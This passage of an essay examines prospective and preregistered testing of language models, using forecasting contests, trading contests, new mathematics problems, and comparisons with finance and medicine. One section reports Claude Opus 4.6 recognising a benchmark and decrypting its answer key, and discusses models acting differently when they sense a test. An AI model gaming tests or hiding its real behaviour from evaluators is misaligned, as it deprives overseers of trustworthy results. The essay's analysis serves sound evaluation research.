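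Randomised trials of language models are slow compared with the pace at which new models appear. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a preregistered trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a medical scenario written by doctors and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever source they liked. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

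This test used written cases, not patients. It still measured what no benchmark of the models alone could, since much of the loss occurred in the conversation between person and model. But GPT-4o was 21 months old when the paper appeared in a journal, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would do as badly with a model from late 2026.

### ForecastBench

For language models, the nearest equivalent of a silent trial is a forecasting contest about real events. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced one that uses only questions with no known answer at the time of submission, so an evaluator doesn't need to know any model's training cutoff.

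Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from databases on topics such as the economy, share prices and armed conflicts. The organisers fix the questions ten days before the forecasts are due, and they include the market's price on that day with each market question. A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, when enough questions have resolved to rank it.

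In 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier contests. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search for recent news. The institute could not distinguish its accuracy from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

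Locking the forecasts in advance doesn't make the scores easy to interpret. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by comparing each forecaster with the market and then converts the result to an index:

$$\text{index} = 100\,\big(1 - \sqrt{B - M + C}\big)$$

*B* is the forecaster's average Brier score, *M* is the market's score on the same questions, and *C* is the market's average score on all questions resolved so far. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003. In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' index was 100 × (1 − √(0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769)), or 75.6.

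| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Always answering 50% scores about 50, so the baseline models had almost no predictive skill without the market price. When given the price, most would have scored better by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, none scored significantly better.

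Without that correction, two did: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had named them three weeks earlier. This is fair for the superforecasters, because they have been the benchmark's reference group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it was at the top of the leaderboard. A preregistered hypothesis must come before the data that test it, and most of the forecasts in the new test had already helped to put Cassi there.

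Another weakness of the comparison with people is that they and the machines answered entirely different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set in July 2024, and the organisers haven't asked them since. The superforecasters' index score has also fallen by almost five points since April, from 80.3, even though their forecasts haven't changed. It fell because harder questions resolved and raised *C*. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

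Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the resolved questions lean towards short time horizons. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the point holds for any new prospective test because questions with short horizons resolve first.

The forecasting site Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes its spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the following season, when the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals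 had beaten the bot team by 20 points.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. The two contests support "equal" well but don't yet support "beat", at least for teams.

Detecting a small difference in forecasting accuracy takes many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses AIA Forecaster, a system that had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest on two resolved ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers also ran a prospective test, but they admitted that its 64 markets were too few. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, it takes about 4,400 questions for a true gap of 0.003 to reach two standard errors. Backtests are popular because they can supply that many questions in an afternoon.

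### Live trading

Trading with real money is also a prospective test, and market prices determine the result. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a public contest called Alpha Arena. When the contest ended about 17 days later, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%.

This result is weak evidence of skill. Seventeen days is 0.047 years, so an annual Sharpe ratio measured over the contest has a standard error of 1/√0.047, or 4.6. By the formula for the best of *N* worthless strategies, the best of six traders with no skill would on average score 1.3 standard errors above zero, which is an annual Sharpe ratio of 6, while most fund managers would be very happy with a true ratio of 1.

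A trader whose true ratio is 1 needs four years for the expected result to be two standard errors above zero, and about half of such traders would still fall short. No company has kept a language model unchanged for that long. A live trading contest can show within two weeks that a system makes reckless bets or misreads its own account, which may be worth knowing, but it can't rank the contestants by skill. The reports of trading profits in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* are even weaker evidence, since people who lost money have less reason to write in. The author says one of the successes could be luck.

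### Newly written problems

Prospective testing is quicker in mathematics than in trading. Organizers keep exam and olympiad problems secret until the day, so a project called MathArena tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems are released. When it started in 2025, its researchers found strong signs that models had been trained on the previous year's problems from a well-known American competition.

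Such problems aren't strictly prospective, because somebody already knows the answers and has to keep them private for the test to work. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried this with research mathematics in *First Proof*. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own work, posted their encrypted proofs, and released the key about a week later. They had found one possible leak. While choosing the questions, they had tried them on commercial models with data sharing switched off, but Google still kept the prompts for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

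The first round had no enforced rules, so nobody could tell how much human help the published solutions had received. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers announced the test in March and set conditions for entry. Systems could use only models that the public could access on 28 May. The organisers ran each system themselves, once, with no further interaction and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty specialists then graded the proofs without knowing which system had produced them. This time, preliminary testing used only services that retained no data.

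Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed minor revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, which puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro through many rounds of work, solved six. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), it cost about $350 a problem. GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four of the nine problems on which the two could be compared, at about $12 a problem. With so few problems, the difference between six and four could easily be chance, and a score of six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%.

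The mathematicians who wrote the problems had also preregistered statements about what was new in their proofs and how hard each problem was. The statement by the geometer Richard Schwartz was especially useful. He warned that his problem was a variant of a conjecture he had already solved in a published paper, and that a system might find the paper and translate its proof. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof, and at least two of them even used the same letters as labels. Without his statement, readers might have taken these solutions for original work on an unpublished problem.

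Castelvecchi (2026) reported the results in *Nature* under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The headline is true by construction because the organisers chose only problems that mathematicians had already solved, which guaranteed people a score of ten out of ten.

A larger set came from a workshop at a Max Planck institute in May 2026. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, collected 100 research-level questions with short answers from 49 mathematicians and tested models in four dated stages:

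| Stage | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The rise from 44 to 91 in single attempts has several causes besides better models. The models could search the web and run code in September but not in May. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with code execution and maximum effort, and 68 with neither. The questions had also been public since June, and every model in the last stage was released after that. Stump and colleagues expect future models to improve on the set "for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematical ability", so they treat the dated results, not a single score, as their finding.

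GPT-5.5's first-stage score of 44% is probably a little too low as well. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five models got it right, and those same attempts supplied the first-stage scores. This favours questions on which the models happened to have bad luck, which is the winner's curse in reverse. With fresh attempts in the second stage, GPT-5.5 rose from 44% to 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15% to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13% to 15%. However, a different company ran the second stage, and its settings may account for some of the change.

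### Open problems

If nobody has solved a problem, no training set can contain the solution, so open research problems are the cleanest possible test. They became a practical one in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results that memorised answers can't explain.

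However, a problem that appears unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers, which was useful, but readers had thought it solved the problems itself.

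Unpublished ideas can also spread. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question in mathematics about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and the proof is computer-checked. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

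The proof is correct whichever account is true. The dispute affects only what we can infer from the proof about AI's ability to find a method unaided. If people at OpenAI had heard which approach looked promising, they could have directed the agents towards it without any leak into the training data. Outsiders can't check either account, but dated records of what the agents received at the start, and of what the company did with customers' prompts, would do much to settle the dispute.

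Open problems also make poor tests. Nobody knows how hard an open problem is or whether it has a solution of the expected kind, so we learn little from a failure. Each problem can be used only once. A company that announces a success doesn't have to mention the problems its agents failed to solve, which is another case of hidden selection. Using a fixed list, such as the 100 most-discussed problems, helps because it includes the failures, though a list drawn up before the results were known would be better.

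### What a preregistered evaluation would state

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A is better than model B at programming. Before running either, she publishes a plan:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A passes at least 3 percentage points more tasks than B |
| Items | The hash of a file containing 500 new tasks and their tests |
| Models | Exact version names, settings and dates of access |
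| Prompts and tools | The full text of the prompt; code execution on, web search off |
| Measure | Share of attempts that pass, averaged over all the tasks |
| Runs | Five per task, with one repeat allowed after a server error |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 2,500 attempts per model, whatever the score |
| Faulty tasks | Two reviewers decide without seeing either model's results |

A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The evaluator can therefore publish the hash of her task file now and the tasks later, and anyone can confirm that she didn't change the tasks in between. The hash doesn't prove that she kept the tasks from a developer.

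The Leipzig results show why the other entries matter. GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions if one success in 20 attempts is enough, but only 52% of its attempts were correct, so an evaluator who hasn't fixed the measure can choose between two very different scores. Evaluators can also change scores by choosing which faulty questions to correct. Stump and colleagues corrected four answers during the later stages, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Those corrections were presumably right, but the last review covered only the questions that every model had failed, so it could raise scores but not lower them. Reviewers who can't see the results don't introduce this bias.

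The stopping rule prevents false positives from repeated checking. If an evaluator compares two equally good models, checks for a significant difference after every 500 attempts, and stops as soon as she finds one, she will find a difference in about 14% of studies with five checks, instead of the intended 5%. Medical trials do allow early checks, but the plan fixes their number and requires stronger evidence at each one.

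Few evaluations of language models come with such a plan, though the trial by Bean and colleagues did. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, fixed the hypotheses and froze the software before having a language model grade 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. That guards against choosing a favourable analysis, but the conference's decisions were already public, so it can't rule out that the model had read about them. First Proof's second round came closest to both safeguards, with rules, entrants and authors' statements fixed before the organisers ran anything.

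Writing a plan takes little time compared with waiting for outcomes. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, gaps of 77 and 56 days. A system that enters ForecastBench on the day of its release would reach the main leaderboard 50 days later, roughly when its successor appears. First Proof's organisers spent more than two months collecting problems, checking the human proofs and recruiting referees, but they published the grades only 13 days after the first run.

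## Where does the comparison with finance and medicine break down?

Preregistration works in much the same way for a drug, a trading rule or a language model. Other safeguards carry over less well, because language models and their tests differ from anything in finance or medicine. Some of these differences make the evaluator's job easier than the analyst's, and others make it harder.

### Ability and profit

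Analysts run backtests to estimate how much a strategy will earn, whereas most benchmark makers want to estimate a model's abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an ability a construct, the social scientists' term for a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. A score on a set of mathematics problems is therefore only evidence of mathematical ability.

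A test of ability doesn't need a cutoff date for what the model may know. A proof that is valid today would have been valid in 1990, and a mathematician who uses a theorem published last year isn't cheating, because knowing the theorem is part of being good at mathematics. A model that answers medical questions ought to know this year's treatment guidelines, and removing everything it learned from after 2015 would make its answers worse. The test is spoiled only if the training data contained the questions with their answers, or something close to them.

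Evaluators can sort tests by asking whether an honest person taking the test could use later knowledge:

| Test | Does the date matter? | What would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, simulated trading, predicting illness from old records | Yes | Anything from after the as-of date |
| Mathematics problems, exam questions | No | The questions with their answers, or close copies |
| Repairing faults in old code | Only for the project's own history | The official fix, or later versions that contain it |

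The comparison only partly holds for repairing old code. A programmer could fairly use a technique invented after the fault was reported, but not a copy of the project's next release.

For tests in the first row, evaluators need either a model with an early training cutoff or events that haven't happened yet. For a mathematics test, an early cutoff is only a convenient way to show that the model hasn't seen the problems, and evaluators can write new problems instead of retraining a model. The analyst can't create another 2008 to test on. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When other researchers wrote similar questions, models did significantly worse on them, and Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination has probably helped to raise GSM8K scores over the years.

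Exposure is a matter of degree, so someone has to judge how closely a training example must resemble a test question before it spoils the test. The duplicates of beginners' Python exercises in Olmo 3's training data show how hard this judgment can be.

Another fair objection is that people use ability scores to make forecasts. A company that chooses a model by its programming score wants to know how well the model will handle next year's code. If the benchmark's tasks come from 2023, the score can go out of date just as a backtest can. Bean and colleagues list predictive validity, or how well a test predicts later performance, among the qualities a benchmark should have.

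Their review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 suggests that many are weak on this point. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. One of their examples is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers.

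A benchmark can be free of contamination and still mislead, because it may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. A backtest at least measures profit, which is what the investor cares about, even if it does so for the wrong years. *Quantifying construct validity* suggests checking whether several benchmarks for the same ability give similar results. This check is sensible, but it won't detect contamination if a developer trained on all of the benchmarks.

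### What publication does

Publishing a trading strategy tends to lower its later returns, while publishing a benchmark tends to raise later scores.

The best-known evidence on trading strategies is *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* by McLean and Pontiff (2016). They collected 97 variables, such as company size, that 80 published studies had found to predict share returns. For each variable, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that the original study expected to do best and betting against the fifth it expected to do worst. The average gain was 0.582% a month in the original studies' sample periods. It was 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

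McLean and Pontiff can separate two causes because of the gap between sample and publication. The gap averaged 56 months, and for most of that time investors couldn't read even a draft online. The 26% drop should therefore come mainly from statistical bias, including hidden selection. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on that bias, because some traders may have heard about the results early. The other 32 percentage points are then a lower limit on how much readers reduced returns by trading on the published pattern.

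Other results support the idea that readers traded. After publication, trading volume increased in the shares concerned, and short selling rose more in the shares that a strategy bets against than in those it buys. Returns were lower for strategies that are cheap to carry out. Statistical bias alone wouldn't explain these changes. McLean and Pontiff also found larger drops for the variables with the highest original returns, but that fits either explanation, since those variables are also the most likely to have been lucky.

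The exact split is less certain. In their 2013 draft, which covered 82 variables, McLean and Pontiff estimated the two drops at about 10% and 35%, and the first was not significantly different from zero. Bailey and López de Prado think that most disappointing strategies were false discoveries from the start. They cite Hou, Xue and Zhang, who tested 452 published patterns. With the smallest companies removed, 65% of the patterns failed an ordinary significance test, and 82% failed a stricter one that partly allowed for multiple testing. McLean and Pontiff's portfolios mostly gave every share equal weight, so small companies counted for more, which may explain some of the disagreement.

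Traders can erase a market pattern by exploiting it, but nothing comparable lowers scores on a benchmark. Once a benchmark is popular, developers keep whichever techniques raise its score, and Bean and colleagues warn that these techniques gradually become suited to that particular test. Scores also rise because the questions spread into training data and because models really do improve. A developer therefore gets no warning like the one an investor gets when live profits fall short of the backtest. Only part of the rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores, for example, reflected real improvement.

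Investors can also use the 58% as a rough discount for a newly published strategy. Evaluators can't work out a similar correction for an old benchmark from its scores alone, because the models' ability and the inflation in their scores rise together.

Publication has broadly the same effect in finance and language model testing, making an old test less informative about the future, but it affects different results. When investors crowd into a real pattern, even an honest backtest becomes a bad guide to the strategy it tested. A clean benchmark score remains true of the model that earned it, because the weights don't change, but publication makes the scores of later models harder to trust.

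### How much luck matters

An analyst has to wait for data. A strategy's expected *t*-statistic, its average excess return divided by the standard error of that average, is roughly

$$t \approx S\sqrt{y}$$

where *S* is the true annual Sharpe ratio and *y* is the number of years. This gives the four years that a strategy with a ratio of 1 needs to reach significance, a *t* of about 2. A developer can run a model on 500 programming tasks in a few hours.

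This greatly affects how much selection distorts the result. Suppose an analyst has four years of data on 27 independent strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 1. The standard error is about 0.5, and the best of 27 is typically about two standard errors too high, so the winner's measured ratio will be about 2, twice its true value. For the 27 model variants tested on 500 tasks, picking the best added only about 3.6 points to a true score of 80%, even if the variants were independent. The analyst badly needs a correction such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, while the developer's customers could ignore the correction and still have a fair idea of what the model can do.

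More data is also easier to get. To halve the noise, the analyst needs another twelve years, and the developer needs another 1,500 tasks.

Finance is also harder because so few strategies work. Bailey and López de Prado point out that competition makes a profitable strategy very unlikely, and that real ones are mostly short-lived. Suppose only one strategy in 100 works, and a significance test passes 80% of the strategies that work and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 strategies, the test will pass on average 0.8 that work and about five that don't, so only about one in seven of those that pass will be real. A new version of a language model, however, is usually better than the last one. If 80 of 100 new versions are real improvements, the same test will pass about 64 of them and only about one of the other 20.

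This argument works well for estimating a model's approximate level and for comparing generations, but it is much weaker for comparing rivals. Leading models often score within a point or two of each other, so a lucky gain of 3.6 points can easily change which one ranks first. We also have no reason to assume in advance that one company's model beats another's released the same month, so the favourable odds in the example no longer apply.

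The hardest benchmarks tend to have fewer than 500 tasks, because experts have to write the problems and each attempt can be expensive. First Proof's second round had only ten problems, and with so few, selection can add far more than 3.6 points. Running the same questions again reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

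Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so even an ordinary margin of error would improve most of them. Deflation is most useful for small benchmarks and narrow leads.

### Models that recognise a test

A trading rule gives the same output whether an analyst is testing it or an investor is using it, but a language model may respond differently in a test because tests often look different from ordinary use.

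In March 2026 Anthropic reported an extreme case involving BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a summary in the OECD's incident database, Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

The effect on the score was small. In its corrections to the report on the model, Anthropic says that an improved filter found 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight answers were still correct, and the score dropped from 86.81% to 86.57%. The case matters more as a warning, because other models may do this more often and other evaluators may not look for it.

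Recognising a test of ability helps a model mainly when it can find the answers, so evaluators can prevent most of the problem by restricting web access. A test of behaviour, such as whether a model helps with dangerous requests, is harder to protect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the error can go in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or behave badly because it detects that a simulation has no real consequences.

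*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 harmful requests and 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, and telling them instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%.

The statement that the situation was real should not have made the models more careful if they were only behaving well for an examiner. Both statements had a similar effect, so these averages show that models respond to how a request is framed, but not that they are safer in tests than in use. Nayan and colleagues still describe test results as an optimistic upper bound on safety. Another of their experiments points the opposite way. A small DeepSeek model refused outright in 16.5% of cases when the task was presented as real,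 and in 10.7% when it was presented as hypothetical. A test that looked artificial would have made that model seem less cautious than it was, although the share of requests it fully complied with hardly changed.

The researchers also ran harmless requests as a control and found almost no difference between conditions. But those requests were identical in every condition, so the control measures random variation between runs, not the effect of adding a sentence. Two other framings provide better evidence: they left average compliance at about 18%, so it's unlikely that adding text would have produced the drop regardless of what the text said.

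These models had at most 32 billion parameters and weren't very good at telling tests from real conversations. The best had an AUROC of 0.714 on that task, compared with 0.819 for people. On examples whose format didn't reveal their purpose, the best score dropped to 0.622. Some models had apparently learned little more than what a benchmark question looks like.

The ability of leading models to recognize tests is already a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model had so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

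Medicine has long dealt with a version of this problem. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may report feeling better, and doctors who know it may judge their progress generously. In a blinded trial, neither knows who is getting the drug and who a placebo. Patients still know they are in a trial, so they may take their pills more reliably than they would outside one. But this affects both groups about equally, so the comparison between them remains fair.

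Evaluators can't rely on the same cancellation, because they often want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, not how much it differs from a control group. Even when they compare two models, one may recognise the test more often than the other. They can make test cases hard to distinguish from real requests, but this takes more work than writing a benchmark question and becomes harder as models improve.

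### Who can punish a false claim

F-Squared paid $35 million after advertising a backtest as a real track record. American rules also restrict how investment advisers may advertise hypothetical performance, including honest backtests, because many investors would misunderstand it. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until a regulator has reviewed its trials, but a developer can advertise a benchmark score without any such review. Laws against deceptive advertising still apply, but deception would probably be hard to prove if the score was real and the developer had only left out the scores of 26 other variants.

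AI arguably needs less enforcement of this kind for everyday tasks. An investor may need years to find out that a strategy doesn't work, and by then the money is gone. A company that chose a programming model because of an inflated score can often discover its mistake within days and switch to a rival. The argument doesn't apply to claims that customers can't easily test, such as how a model would behave in a rare emergency or whether it would help someone make a weapon.

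Finance is also a poor example to follow on hidden selection, where medicine does better despite its late registrations. Bailey and López de Prado complain that medical journals impose strict controls for multiple testing, while most finance journals don't require authors to declare how many computer trials they ran. They compare academic finance to medicine between 1950 and 2000, when tobacco companies paid for studies that supported their business, and warn that the field risks being seen as a pseudoscience. The F-Squared case fits part of their complaint, because the SEC punished the firm for false statements, not for trying several portfolio designs.

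Much of the outside checking of leading AI developers in late 2026 rests on voluntary agreements. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

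Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know that the missing evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

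OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published terms that show how much access varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

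In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the full version of the report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

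Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

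The main difference from finance is that evaluators of language models can't force companies to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that the people involved are too close socially to meet an accountant's standards of independence. The criticism about authority seems right, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. But evaluators who can only publish may still influence a company that cares about its reputation, and they can tell the public if it ends their access.

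These programmes concentrate on safety, and neither Apollo nor Transluce is assigned to audit advertised benchmark scores. People working inside a company could find out things outsiders can't, such as how many variants it tested or whether its training data contained the benchmark questions. But under Transluce's terms, OpenAI could ask to leave both facts out of the report.
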